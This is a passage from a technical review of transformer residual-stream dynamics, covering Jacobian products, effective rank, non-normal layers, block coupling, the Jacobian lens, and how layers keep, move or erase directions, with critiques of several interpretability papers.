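Unlike one-step prediction, this test follows a change through all the remaining layers, so the near-perfect result for GPT-2 large is strong evidence that the maps capture how that model passes on small changes along these directions. But the 32 dimensions were chosen for one concept at a time, so the result does not show that 32 dimensions can describe the whole stream. The correlations would also be unchanged if every prediction were too large by the same factor.

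Nettasinghe and Joseph argue that larger models have simpler local dynamics. Their evidence comes from three sizes of one model family, and the trend does not appear in every task. They suggest this may be because larger models respond more stably to small changes, but they do not test this explanation.

They also used the predictions to spread an intervention over several layers. If adding one unit at layer k changes the final score by gₖ, adding an amount proportional to gₖ at each layer achieves a given total change with the smallest sum of squared amounts. In tests on GPT-2 large itself, adding the same amount at every layer often required a sum two to five times as large.

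This ratio also measures how much the effect on the concept varies across layers. In the linear approximation, it equals the average of gₖ² divided by the square of the average gₖ. A ratio of 2 therefore means that the standard deviation of the effects equals their mean, and a ratio of 5 means that it is twice their mean.

### When the data determine the modes

DMD always returns eigenvectors and eigenvalues, so it is important to know when another sample would give the same ones. *Intrinsic Structure* proves conditions under which this holds for the eigenvalues. It treats a token's attention output u as an outside input and fits

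g(h(l+1)) = A·g(h(l)) + B·u(l),

where g is a list of measurements of the state.

The eigenvalues of a given linear map A have an advantage over directions of variance because they do not depend on the coordinates. An invertible change of coordinates T turns A into TAT⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues. Rescaling the channels is one such change, and it can alter which direction SVD ranks first.

The proof that the fit recovers the eigenvalues as the amount of data grows relies on two main conditions. The measurements must be closed under the layer, meaning that each measurement's next value is a linear combination of the current measurements and the input. The attention outputs must also vary in every direction, because otherwise the effects of A and B are indistinguishable in the data. Under these conditions, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, where M is the number of samples.

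Estimating individual eigenvectors reliably requires a third condition, that the eigenvalues lie far enough apart. Suppose A is diagonal with entries of 0.981 and 0.980, and sampling error adds 0.001 to both off-diagonal entries. The eigenvalues change by only about 0.0006, but the eigenvectors rotate by 32 degrees. In the fits to language models, the closest eigenvalues were 0.003 to 0.008 apart, which is often less than the difference between fits to separate halves of the data.

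This makes individual modes extremely hard to recover. In theory, recovering GPT-2 small's eigenvalues would take about 10 million samples and recovering its eigenvectors about 6 × 10¹⁶, though both estimates depend on an unknown constant. The largest fit used about 400,000 samples. The estimated eigenvalues converged for all three models as the data grew, but only Qwen3-8B-Base reached the predicted rate. In GPT-2 small, halving the error would take about eleven times as much data, rather than the predicted four.

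The modes themselves reproduced poorly across samples. *Intrinsic Structure* selected the 16 modes that contributed most to a task in which GPT-2 small has to work out which of two people a sentence refers to. Subspaces from different samples had a median agreement of 0.29. Fingerprints can identify a subject without reproducing closely, so this result is consistent with Kayal and Dashti's 97% retrieval rate.

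The closure condition also holds only approximately in real models, and the resulting error does not disappear with more data. For the main set of measurements, the relative prediction error was 0.15 to 0.30. Two versions of Pythia-160M that differed only in their random seed had clearly different eigenvalues. A stable eigenvalue may therefore be a property of one trained model and one set of measurements, not of the architecture.

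The eigenvalues also depend on how the fit treats attention. Part of a token's attention output depends on the token's own state, so a researcher can assign that part to A or to B. Changing this assignment moved the eigenvalues by 5 to 9 times the difference between fits to separate halves of the data. If attention helps to preserve a mode, a fit that treats attention as an outside input can give the mode a shorter half-life than a fit like Kayal and Dashti's, which includes attention in the map. Researchers who report a half-life therefore need to specify which parts of the layer it covers.

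With the logarithm of the norm added to the measurements, the largest eigenvalue in GPT-2 small was 1.137, close to the measured growth factor of 1.111 per layer. The other two models gave similar matches. These matches are weaker evidence than they first appear, and not a clear independent check. If the norm grows by a constant factor, its logarithm rises by a constant amount, which corresponds to an eigenvalue of 1, so the match must involve other measurements in the fit.

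*Intrinsic Structure* also compared the fitted modes with principal components. Removing eight principal components from layer 9 of GPT-2 small eliminated 60% of the model's preference for the correct name in the sentence task, while removing eight fitted modes eliminated 25%. Removing random directions never eliminated more than 7%. Principal components also predicted the state one layer later better than the fitted modes did, with an advantage of 0.48 on a scale where 0 is the best possible prediction and 1 is the result for random directions. Nine layers later, the advantage had fallen to 0.12, but the fitted modes did not predict better than principal components at any distance tested.

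## Which perturbations survive to the output

The eigenvalues of a map fitted to many texts depend on the sample and on how attention is treated. Differentiating a layer's equations gives its Jacobian exactly for one text, without any fitting. Multiplying the Jacobians of successive layers shows which small changes reach the end of the network, and how strongly.

### Jacobians, their products and temporary growth

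A layer's Jacobian J has one row and one column per channel. The entry in row i and column j is the change in output channel i per unit of change in input channel j. Because the layer adds to its input, J = I + R, where R is the Jacobian of the added part alone. A small change δ to a token's row becomes J·δ one layer later, and the product

P(l) = J(L−1) · … · J(l+1) · J(l)

turns a small change before layer l into the resulting change in the final state.

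The SVD of a Jacobian pairs input directions with output directions. A change of length 1 along an input direction becomes a change of length σ, the singular value, along the matching output direction. An eigenvector stays on its own line and is multiplied by its eigenvalue, so eigenvalues describe what would happen if the same matrix were applied many times. A text goes through the network only once, so the singular values of P measure how well perturbations survive to the last layer.

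In a normal matrix, which has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, each singular value is the absolute value of an eigenvalue. In a non-normal matrix, the singular values can differ greatly from the eigenvalues' absolute values. For example, the matrix with rows (0.8, 2) and (0, 0.8) maps a state (a, b) to (0.8a + 2b, 0.8b). Its only eigenvalue is 0.8, so applying it repeatedly shrinks any state towards zero. But the state (0, 1) first grows, because each layer adds twice the second coordinate to the first, and this initially outweighs the decay. Its length is 2.2 after one layer, 4.1 after four and 2.7 after ten, and it doesn't fall below its starting length until layer 17, about half the depth of a 32-layer network. The matrix's largest singular value is 2.28, so an SVD would show that a state can grow in a single layer.

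The Schur form separates the two effects by writing any matrix, in perpendicular (possibly complex) coordinates, as Λ + N. Λ holds the eigenvalues on the diagonal, and N, the non-normal part, holds everything above it. In the example, N's only nonzero entry is 2, which contributes 4 of the 5.28 sum of squared entries, or 76%.

### The product in three trained models

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, a 2026 preprint, Fernando and Guitchounts computed the Jacobians of every layer in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B at the last token of 1,000 WikiText-2 passages. They passed each last-token state through the layer with no other tokens present, so the token could attend only to itself, with a weight of 1. In the original passage, its attention would have spread over all the earlier tokens as well. The Jacobians are therefore exact for this single-token computation, but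 not for the layer as it ran on the passage.

The early layers are strongly non-normal. In Llama, N accounts for 83% of the sum of squared entries in the early layers and 22% near the end. Late layers look closer to normal mainly because the identity matrix from the skip connection makes up more of J. The size of R relative to J falls from 0.96 to 0.52, but R stays far from normal at every depth.

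Fernando and Guitchounts describe the early layers as near-pure rotators, which is confusing because rotations are normal matrices and these layers are the furthest from normal. They also report that about 98% of the eigenvalues are complex in every layer of every model, and conclude that transformers route information through rotations. But almost 99% of the eigenvalues of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of random Gaussian numbers are complex too, since only about √(2 × 4,096/π), or 51, are real on average.

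The full product of the layer Jacobians has an effective rank of 6.7 in Llama and 5.9 in Gemma. In OLMo, it is about 326 before training and 42 after. To find out what causes the low values, Fernando and Guitchounts put every layer's Jacobian into Schur form, multiplied its non-normal part N by a constant, and recomputed the product.

| Model | Full product | Stack with N unchanged | N removed | N doubled |
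|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.7 | 7.1 | 45.4 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 5.9 | 5.9 | 39.3 | 1.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 42 | 55.5 | 314 | 12.4 |

Removing N raised the effective rank about sixfold in all three models, but hardly changed it in untrained OLMo. Replacing N with random numbers of the same total size also raised the effective rank, to 216 in Llama and 349 in OLMo, so the size of N alone does not explain the effect. Keeping the trained N but placing it in random coordinates gave an effective rank of 16.5 in Llama, fairly close to the original, and 305 in OLMo. The triangular pattern therefore accounts for most of the effect in Llama, while in OLMo the effect also depends on the trained coordinates.

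The product calculation kept only the 512 strongest directions at each step, which caps the effective rank at 512, so untrained OLMo's 326 may be far too low. The reported fall to 42 is a factor of eight, whereas Fernando and Guitchounts state two orders of magnitude. The true fall may be larger than the reported one. The Schur form also isn't unique. Listing the eigenvalues in a different order gives different coordinates and a different N, which could change how far the effective rank recovers.

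Fernando and Guitchounts also looked for the channels that the Jacobians amplify most. They grouped channels with correlated activations, then compared channels linked to several groups (bridging channels) with channels linked mostly to one. In trained OLMo, bridging channels had significantly larger gains in 24 of 32 layers, compared with none before training. The median difference was small, at a quarter of a standard deviation. In Llama, the number of layers with a significant effect ranged from 1 to 16 depending on the grouping algorithm. In Gemma, 4 layers showed the effect and 13 showed the opposite.

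### Dominant directions and surviving directions

Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that of Llama's 4,096 input directions, "only about seven survive end-to-end". Effective rank does not support this, because it measures how many directions dominate the sum of squares and does not show whether the others have disappeared.

Consider 32 identical layers with 4,096 channels. Each layer keeps its input and adds 5 times the input's coefficient along v to a perpendicular direction u, so its Jacobian is J = I + 5uvᵀ. The coefficient along v never changes, so every layer adds the same amount, and the product of all 32 Jacobians is I + 160uvᵀ. Its effective rank is 4.7, which is lower than Llama's. Yet 4,094 of its singular values are exactly 1, one is about 160, and only one is small. The effective rank is low because one direction is amplified far more than the rest. Every eigenvalue of J is 1 and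 its non-normal part is 5uvᵀ, so removing that part leaves the identity matrix, with an effective rank of 4,096. A low effective rank that disappears when the non-normal part is removed, as in the Llama experiment, can therefore occur even when nearly every direction survives to the output.

A calculation that keeps 512 of Llama's 4,096 directions can't show what happened to the other 3,584. The weaker directions may have shrunk to nothing, in which case the claim would be right. Counting the surviving directions would require all the singular values and a threshold for survival, such as half the original strength.

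A direction with a singular value of 1 may still have little influence on the prediction. The final normalisation divides by the row's length, which grew 8.8-fold in the Llama measurement given earlier, so a change that isn't amplified shrinks to about a ninth of its original relative size. Strongly amplified directions therefore have an advantage at the output.

The paper also treats the effective rank as an upper bound on how many independent features can pass from the embedding to the output. But a Jacobian describes only the effect of small changes, and replacing one word with another is a large change. Many different words could produce different final states even if the Jacobian at each word had only a few strong directions, because those directions can differ from word to word.

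Fernando and Guitchounts cite similar results from other methods as support. One is from Golden's *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, which freezes every nonlinear factor in the network at its value for a given input. This produces a linear map specific to that input, called a detached Jacobian. According to Fernando and Guitchounts, the map's stable rank falls to between 1 and 3 over the full depth of Llama 3.2 3B.

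A detached Jacobian does not measure sensitivity. In the earlier example, the frozen map for x² at x = 3 was 3x. If x rises by 0.1, the true output rises by 0.61, while the ordinary derivative predicts 0.6 and the detached map predicts only 0.3. Stable rank and effective rank also count directions differently. In the earlier example with one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1, the stable rank was 2 and the effective rank was 20. A stable rank of 1 to 3 and an effective rank of 7 are therefore measurements of different quantities. Both indicate that a few directions dominate, but they do not establish how many directions survive to the output.

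### Do layers read what the previous layer wrote?

If each layer wrote mainly into the directions that the next layer amplifies, a few directions could be amplified repeatedly. Fernando and Guitchounts tested for this by measuring forward alignment, the subspace overlap between one layer's 64 strongest output directions and the next layer's 64 strongest input directions. The average overlap was 0.016 in Llama, where chance is also 0.016, and 0.032 in trained OLMo. In Gemma it was 0.016, below that model's chance level of 0.025. They conclude that neighbouring layers coordinate weakly at most.

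Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024) seem to report the opposite in *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*. In more than 30 language models, they found that the strongest singular vectors of different layers' Jacobians line up, especially between nearby layers. This coupling was absent in untrained models and developed during training.

Their measure is different. They take the top K input directions V and output directions U of one layer, and use them to rewrite the Jacobian R of another layer, without its skip connection, as

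A = UᵀRV.

If the two layers share their singular vectors, A is diagonal and its entries are the singular values of R. Coupling is 1 minus the distance between A and the diagonal matrix of R's singular values, divided by the sum of those values. Coupling is high when both layers amplify the same inputs and write to the same outputs, whether or not those outputs feed the next layer's inputs.

| | Forward alignment | Block coupling |
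|---|---|---|
| Source | Fernando and Guitchounts | Aubry and colleagues |
| Directions compared | One layer's outputs with the next layer's inputs | Inputs with inputs, and outputs with outputs |
| Skip connection | Included, and removed in a second test | Removed |
| Layers compared | Neighbours | All pairs |
| Context for attention | The token alone | The whole prompt |
| Jacobians | Averaged over 1,000 passages | Taken separately for each prompt |

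The toy stack is consistent with both findings. Every layer's R is 5uvᵀ, so all layers share the input direction v and the output direction u, and their coupling is perfect. Since u and v are perpendicular, the forward alignment of R is zero, and the amplified component grows by the same amount at every layer. It would grow by a constant percentage only if later layers amplified what earlier ones wrote, which forward alignment measures.

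Removing the skip connection brings the measurements somewhat closer together. The forward alignment of R averages 0.060 in trained OLMo, nearly four times chance, and reaches 0.09 to 0.15 in layers 6 to 14. In Llama it stays close to chance, at 0.019. But chance-level alignment between neighbouring layers does not rule out communication between distant ones, because the residual stream can carry what layer 3 wrote directly to layer 20.

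The coupling score also has a baseline problem, because it depends partly on how even the singular values are. Suppose a layer's top K singular values are all equal and its directions are unrelated to another layer's, so that A is zero. By the published formula, the coupling is still 1 − 1/√K, which is 0.68 for K = 10 and 0.95 for K = 410, a tenth of the channels in a model with 4,096. If one singular value dominates instead, the same lack of alignment gives a score close to zero.

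This matters for the best-known result, in which Aubry and colleagues averaged the coupling between layers for each model, with K set to a tenth of the channels, and found that the average explained 80% of the variance in benchmark scores. Some of that relationship could come from evenness rather than alignment. The plots of A itself are better evidence of alignment, because they show a clear diagonal with little around it in trained models but not in untrained ones.

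### How averaging changes the result

Fernando and Guitchounts calculated the eigenvalues and Schur forms from one averaged Jacobian per layer. They do not specify whether they also used averaged Jacobians for the full products behind the 6.7 and 5.9 figures. The unchanged stacks in the Schur experiment do use averages. They gave almost the same values as the full products for Llama and Gemma but a different value for OLMo, so the comparison doesn't establish whether the full products used averages too.

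Averaging Jacobians across texts can lower the effective rank of their product. Suppose two successive layers both reverse the sign of one direction in the same half of all texts and leave it unchanged in the rest. The two reversals cancel, so the direction passes through both layers unchanged in every text. But each layer's average gain along it is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the product of the averaged Jacobians loses the direction. A bottleneck in averaged Jacobians may therefore arise partly because averaging removes directions that the layers treat differently from text to text.

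Averaging Jacobians across texts can raise the effective rank. If one text's Jacobian stretches two directions by 10 and 1, and another's stretches them by 1 and 10, each has an effective rank of 1.06. Their average stretches both directions by 5.5 and has an effective rank of 2. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that when many matrices have the same steeply falling singular values but assign them to shared directions at random, the singular values of the average become equal.

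To see what happens in real models, they computed 768 Jacobians from the middle layer to the last layer in each of Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B, using 96 prompts that included news, recipes, computer code and several languages. The singular values and singular vectors of the average Jacobian differed visibly from those of the individual Jacobians. The average therefore represents a typical Jacobian poorly, and a low effective rank in the average needs checking on single texts.

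### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable representations form a global workspace in language models*, a July 2026 Anthropic paper by Gurnee and colleagues, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which deliberately uses averaging to find directions that influence what a model will say. Ostrow and colleagues describe the method in four steps.

1. Choose a layer l and a token position t, and compute the Jacobian from that state to the final state τ positions later.
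2. Average over lags τ from 1 to some maximum H, and then over many positions and texts. Call the result K.
3. Multiply a state from layer l by K.
4. Apply the final normalisation and the output matrix to get a probability for every token.

The logit lens skips the second and third steps, as if K were the identity matrix. The tuned lens trains a matrix to match the model's final predictions. K instead describes how small changes affect later tokens. Because its lags start at 1, K excludes the effect on the token's own final state and covers only paths through attention. The product in Fernando and Guitchounts, by contrast, covers only a token's effect on itself.

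Each vocabulary item also has a direction in the stream at layer l, given by Kᵀ times its output vector. Moving a state along this direction tends to raise the item's score at later positions. Gurnee and colleagues approximate each state by a sparse combination of these directions with nonnegative coefficients. They call the part this captures the J-space, and it never held more than 10% of the variance. When they asked Claude to concentrate on one subject while solving an unrelated problem, the lens detected that subject. They compare the J-space to a global workspace, a term from cognitive science for a small store of information that many mental processes share.

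Ostrow and colleagues set out to explain which directions get through the averaging. For a direction v of length 1, they split the strength of the lens into three factors:

‖Kv‖ = a · ρ(lag) · ρ(context).

The magnitude a is the size of the response to a change along v, averaged over all lags and texts. Lag coherence, ρ(lag), is the fraction of that size left after averaging the responses over later positions, and context coherence, ρ(context), is the fraction left after averaging them over texts.

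Suppose a change along one direction has an average response of 4, a lag coherence of 0.5 and a context coherence of 0.2. Its strength in the lens is the product of the three, 0.4. A second direction with a response of 1 and both coherences at 0.9 has a strength of 0.81, so the lens ranks it higher even though the first has four times the effect in a typical text. A strong but context-dependent mode can therefore reach the output in every text and barely show up in the lens.

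None of the factors involves the variance of the states, so a direction the lens selects can explain nearly all of the variance or nearly none. This is consistent with the J-space's small share of the variance but doesn't predict it, because a 90% share would be consistent too.

The three-factor formula holds for any collection of matrices because the intermediate averages cancel, so Ostrow and colleagues tested whether its factors correspond to anything recognisable in a trained network. They trained two-layer transformers with 128 channels on sequences generated by three hidden states, and varied one property of the states at a time.

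- The states survived from one token to the next with probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. The lens ranked them by survival probability, as predicted.
- The states moved around a ring of eight positions by 0, 2 or 4 positions per token. Faster movement makes successive responses cancel. The lens ranked the slower states higher in every training run when applied to the embeddings, and in all but one when applied after the first layer.
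- The meaning of the visible symbols sometimes flipped depending on the previous token. The lens still gave the right order, but context coherence varied less than the theory predicted.

They also predicted the survival probability at which two states should swap places in the ranking. In the transformers, the swap occurred within about 0.07 of the prediction. The models were small and the tasks were easy, and nobody has yet tested the ranking in a large model.

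Yan and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation, treating the lens as an approximation to the best linear prediction of the final state from the earlier one, which would make it closely related to the tuned lens. Ostrow and colleagues object that the argument relies on a result for Gaussian data, and residual streams contain massive activations that are far from Gaussian.

Averaging over lags favours modes that act the same way on many later tokens, such as the topic of a document. To find faster-changing modes, Ostrow and colleagues multiply the Jacobian at each lag by a wave of a chosen frequency before averaging. At half a cycle per token, responses that alternate in sign add up and steady ones cancel. In the ring experiment, changing the frequency changed which hidden state the lens favoured. In language models, the method might suit syntax, which changes from word to word.

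### Following injected modes through a small model

Products of Jacobians describe infinitesimal changes, but Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026), in *Relevant and Irrelevant*, injected finite perturbations and measured how long they lasted. The title comes from renormalisation, a method in physics that repeatedly discards fine detail and tracks what remains. A perturbation is relevant if it grows under this process and irrelevant if it shrinks. Haggi-Mani and Rish treat each layer as one step of the process.

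Haggi-Mani and Rish trained two models with six layers and 64 channels to fill in missing symbols in sequences from a Markov chain, in which each symbol depends only on the one before. One model was a transformer, and the other had the same design without attention. The Markov chain has its own modes, which decay at different rates. A mode with eigenvalue 0.86 loses 14% of its strength with each symbol, so it carries information over many symbols, while a mode with eigenvalue 0.02 almost disappears after one. They expected the transformer to preserve the chain's slow modes across its layers and suppress the fast ones.

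They added a small amount of one mode to the first token and compared its altered and original states at every layer. The decay length is the number of layers over which the cosine distance between the two states falls to 37% of its starting value. The table gives the decay lengths they report for chains with long-range structure.

| Eigenvalue of the chain's mode | Decay length without attention | Decay length in the transformer |
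|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 2.2 | 6.8 |
| 0.81 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| 0.67 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| 0.30 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 0.14 | 1.8 | 6.6 |
| 0.02 | No reliable fit | 1.3 |

Perturbations lasted longer in the transformer than in the other model in every row that allows a comparison, but they faded faster in the transformer in chains with almost no long-range structure. Attention therefore makes perturbations last longer or fade faster depending on the training data.

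The evidence that the transformer favours slow modes is much weaker. Haggi-Mani and Rish cite the fact that its longest decay length is 5.4 times its shortest, compared with 1.3 times in the model without attention. But the shortest value comes from the last row, where the model without attention has no reliable fit. Without that row, the transformer's ratio falls to 1.7. A mode with an eigenvalue of 0.14 lasts almost as long as the slowest one, and decay length correlates less with the eigenvalue in the transformer (0.44) than in the model without attention (0.55). Haggi-Mani and Rish acknowledge that the predicted order does not clearly appear, and suggest that each injected mode excites a mixture of the network's own modes.

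Cosine distance was chosen so that growth in the norm would not affect the result, but it does. For a small change at right angles to the row, the cosine distance is about half the square of the change's relative size. If the change survives intact while the row grows by 25% per layer, the distance falls by a factor of 1.25², or about 1.56, at each layer. That gives a decay length of 2.2 layers, which is close to the value for the model without attention. The perturbations in that model may therefore have shrunk only relative to the row.

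The longest decay lengths exceed the depth of the network, so they are extrapolations. Non-normal layers can make a perturbation grow before it fades, but the fits exclude any perturbation that did this.

### Slow modes from a single block

Estimating a lifetime from a single layer would take much less computation. Chae (2026), in the single-author preprint *Infrared Organization and Critical Cognitive Field Formation in Transformer Dynamics*, does this with the eigenvalues of one block at a time. The main measurements use the step from layer 10 to layer 11 in Pythia-410M, on the first eight tokens of one prompt. With 1,024 channels per token, the Jacobian has 8,192 eigenvalues.

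Chae converts each eigenvalue λ into a decay rate, −ln|λ|, keeps the positive rates, and plots how many modes have each rate. Modes with rates near zero decay slowly. During training, more modes moved towards zero. The density near zero was almost flat, following a power law with an exponent of about −0.1. A sum of exponential decays with these rates falls roughly as 1/t, much more slowly than any single exponential. Other layers, 16-token inputs and two other Pythia sizes gave similar results. Chae interprets the pattern as a universal form of collective memory, close to a critical point like those in physics.

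However, almost any smooth set of eigenvalues would produce a flat density of rates near zero. For absolute values close to 1, the rate is approximately 1 − |λ|, so if the density of absolute values varies smoothly near 1, the density of rates must level off near zero. Eigenvalues spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 would produce this flat density without any memory or criticality. The skip connection makes values near 1 likely even before training, and in untrained OLMo, Fernando and Guitchounts found the eigenvalues clustered tightly around 1 in every layer but the first. Chae found fewer slow modes in untrained Pythia than in trained Pythia, so the eigenvalues at initialisation evidently differ between models.

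The word "collective" is also doubtful, because causal attention prevents a later token from affecting an earlier one. If the Jacobian's rows and columns are sorted by token, all the blocks on one side of the diagonal are therefore zero, and its eigenvalues are exactly those of its diagonal blocks. For instance, the matrix with rows (0.9, 0) and (c, 0.8) has eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.8 whatever c is. So the 8,192 eigenvalues describe only how each of the eight tokens responds to a change in itself. This may also be why longer inputs gave similar plots, since they only add more diagonal blocks. The effects between tokens do appear in the singular values, which Chae's method does not use.

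Even for one token, a block's eigenvalues do not determine how long a mode lasts if later blocks act differently on the same directions. In the earlier pair of layers, the eigenvalues were 0.5 but the combined stretch was 4.5. Eigenvalues can also overstate how long a mode lasts. Suppose one block keeps channel 1 and halves channel 2, and the next halves channel 1 and keeps channel 2. Each block has an eigenvalue of 1, which suggests a mode that never decays, but together they halve both channels. If the pair repeats, every mode falls to a quarter of its strength after four layers.

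Chae also analyses maps that span several blocks and reports the same flat density. But the method treats each map as one unit of time, however many blocks it contains, so a rate of 0.1 means a loss of about 10% over one block for a single-block map and over ten blocks for a ten-block map. Similar plots for these two maps would therefore imply lifetimes, in layers, that differ by a factor of ten.

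## How layers keep, move and erase a direction

A vector that one layer adds to a token's residual stream stays there unless later layers write in the same or opposite direction. Later layers may cancel the vector by writing its negative, or copy it to other tokens' residual streams in a different form. Most of the cases researchers have traced in detail come from small models.

### A direction kept for one layer and then erased

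*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* suggested that some components clear space in the stream, because a transformer has far more neurons and attention outputs than channels to hold them. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues traced a case in a model with four layers and 512 channels. If b is the vector that a component wrote and h is a later state of the row, their projection ratio is

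h·b / |b|².

A ratio of 1 means b is fully present, and 0 means it is gone. For example, if b is (2, 0) and the row is (2, 5), the ratio is 1. If a later head adds (−1.8, 1), the row becomes (0.2, 6) and the ratio falls to 0.1.

On 300 samples of training text, the ratio for one head in the first layer rose to about 1 when the head wrote its output. It stayed there through the second layer, whose blocks made almost no net change along the direction of that output. The third layer's attention block cut the ratio to 0.12. Six of that block's eight heads wrote against the first-layer head's output, and together they removed a median of 91% of it.

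Janiak and colleagues tested whether these heads respond to the vector itself by subtracting it from the input to the heads' value matrices, which determine what a head copies. The ratio after the block was then 0.91, so the heads erase the vector mainly in response to its presence in that input.

Erasure makes direct logit attribution misleading, because this method estimates a component's effect by multiplying its output by the output matrix and ignores how later layers respond. In a prompt that ends with "Michigan", the early head seemed to raise the logit of the correct next token, "State". But this effect stayed the same when the head received input from unrelated texts, so the head's output along that token's direction must be nearly constant. At least some of what the later heads erase may therefore be a shared vector that carries no information about the text. The experiment does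 not show whether anything in the second layer used the vector before the later heads erased it.

### Opposite writes in large models

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a weaker form of erasure in much larger models. They measured the cosines between the vectors that different layers add to the same token, using about 100,000 tokens. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 models, the vectors from adjacent layers had an average cosine of about −0.2, mostly in the first two thirds of the network. Vectors from layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or positively related. GPT-2 and Phi models did not show this pattern.

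Chance cannot explain a cosine of −0.2 in 4,096 channels, where the cosine between random vectors has a standard deviation of 0.016. Training produces the pattern, which in OLMo 7B was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%. Gahtan and colleagues measured correlated updates using CKA, which ignores sign, so their result is compatible with negative cosines.

If both layers add vectors of the same length, a cosine of −0.2 means the later layer removes 20% of what the earlier one wrote. It might weaken the whole vector by a fifth, or erase a few of its directions completely and leave the rest alone. To tell these apart, Patrawala and colleagues took the Jacobian R of the part that the later layer adds, averaged it with its transpose, and computed the eigenvectors of the result. Each eigenvalue is the amount the layer adds along its eigenvector when the input changes by 1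 in that direction. An eigenvalue of −1 cancels the change along that direction, and 0 leaves it alone.

Patrawala and colleagues examined the fifty eigenvectors with the largest shares of the earlier layer's output, which held at least 15% of its variance. The eigenvalues clustered near −1 and near 0.5 where the two layers opposed each other, and near zero where they did not. Opposition was more common on tokens that depend on context, such as line breaks and digits, than on ordinary words. They suggest that a layer adds several candidate features and the next layer uses context to remove the wrong ones, but they did not test this directly.

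An eigenvalue of −1 can also mean that a layer has moved a direction instead of erasing it. If a layer rotates a plane by 90 degrees, it removes each vector from its old direction and writes it at full strength to a perpendicular one. Both eigenvalues in this test are then −1, although the layer has lost no information. But steady rotation would not explain the negative cosines, because successive steps around a circle point in similar directions. Refitting the probe after the later layer would show whether the information is still there.

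### Moving a direction to another token

Attention reads from one token's row and writes to another's. Suppose token 3 has a coefficient of 4 along v, and a head at token 9 gives token 3 an attention weight of 0.5. If the head's matrix turns v into 0.8u, token 9 gains 0.5 × 0.8 × 4 = 1.6 along u, ignoring normalisation. Token 3 keeps its coefficient of 4 along v. Anyone who tracks only token 9 will see a direction appear that wasn't in that row before.

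In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) studied a signal that moves this way in GPT-2 small. They used a task in which the model must complete sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. Earlier work had identified the attention heads involved. Researchers number heads by layer and by position within the layer, starting from zero.

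1. Head 3.0 detects a repeated name and writes a marker to a name's row.
2. "Inhibition" heads, such as 7.9 and 8.10, read the marker and write a signal to the last token's row.
3. Head 9.9, a "mover" head, uses the last token's row to decide where to attend. The signal makes it attend less to "John", so it copies "Mary".

From layer 3 to layer 9, the model carries the fact that John is repeated, but in different rows and along different directions. Measuring the cosine of one row, or the overlap with the original marker, would miss most of this path.

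### Channels of one or two dimensions

Merullo and colleagues looked for the directions that carry these signals in the weights. A later head can read an earlier head's output through its query, key or value matrix. As Ferrando and colleagues explain, a composition score measures how strongly a writing matrix W₁ feeds a reading matrix W₂:

‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖).

For whole heads, this score was too noisy to separate pairs known to interact from random pairs. SVD splits each head's matrix in GPT-2 small into up to 64 components, each of which writes along a single direction. The whole head's squared score is the average of the components' squared scores, weighted by their squared singular values. If all 64 singular values are equal, and one component scores 0.3 while the other 63 each score 0.05, the whole head scores only 0.06.

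Scoring the components separately revealed the channels. One component of inhibition head 8.6 had a score with mover head 9.9 that was five standard deviations above the average for that head. Head 3.0 communicated with the inhibition heads mainly through two components. The method worked for signals that enter through queries and values, but not for a test case in which the signal enters through keys.

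A high score between layers 3 and 7 means the later head reads almost the same direction that the earlier head writes, with no correction for drift. Such narrow channels are compatible with the near-chance alignment between adjacent layers in the Jacobian measurements, because one shared direction would add only 1/64, or about 0.016, to the overlap of two 64-dimensional subspaces.

Weights alone cannot show that a signal persists from one layer to a later one, so Merullo and colleagues edited the channels. They measured the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the repeated one. Removing the best-scoring component of a single inhibition head generally reduced this difference by 7 to 14%, although removing the one from head 7.3 had little effect. Scaling one component of head 8.10 up or down switched which name the mover head avoided. This component encodes whether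 the name to avoid came first or second, regardless of what the name is.

In a harder task, the model sees a list of objects, sees the list again with one missing, and has to name the missing object. Three inhibition components together spanned a space whose regions corresponded to positions in the list. Setting the components to the region for the right position raised accuracy on three objects from 64% to 86%. With eight objects, the edited model's accuracy reached about 51%, roughly the unedited model's accuracy with four. With nine or ten objects, the regions became small and fragmented.

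The gain is evidence that a three-dimensional signal can control which item the model retrieves, and that the unedited model often fails to set this signal correctly. It does not show that the edited model got better at finding the answer on its own, because the researchers used the correct answer's position to choose the region.

### Circuits made of singular directions

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) extended this approach to the feed-forward blocks. They applied SVD to each head and feed-forward matrix of GPT-2 small and gave every singular direction a mask between 0 and 1. They trained the masks to keep the model's predictions close to the original ones while using as few directions as possible. Except in the matrices that set attention weights, they replaced masked directions with activations from a slightly altered prompt instead of zeros.

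| Task | Directions kept | Accuracy with masks | Original accuracy | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 9% | 70% | 79% | 77% |
| Choosing a larger number | 5% | Not reported | Not reported | 33% |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 3% | 75% | 77% | 86% |

The masks preserved the pronoun task well and the name task fairly well. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi also describe the impact on the number task as minimal, which is hard to reconcile with an exact match of 33%. Exact match is strict for this task, though, because several numbers can be right.

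GPT-2 small has about 37,000 singular directions, so if the nine per cent figure applies to the whole model, about 3,200 remain, or about four times the number of channels in the stream. The result shows that each component uses a small part of its capacity for a task, but it doesn't show that a few modes of the stream are enough for the whole task.

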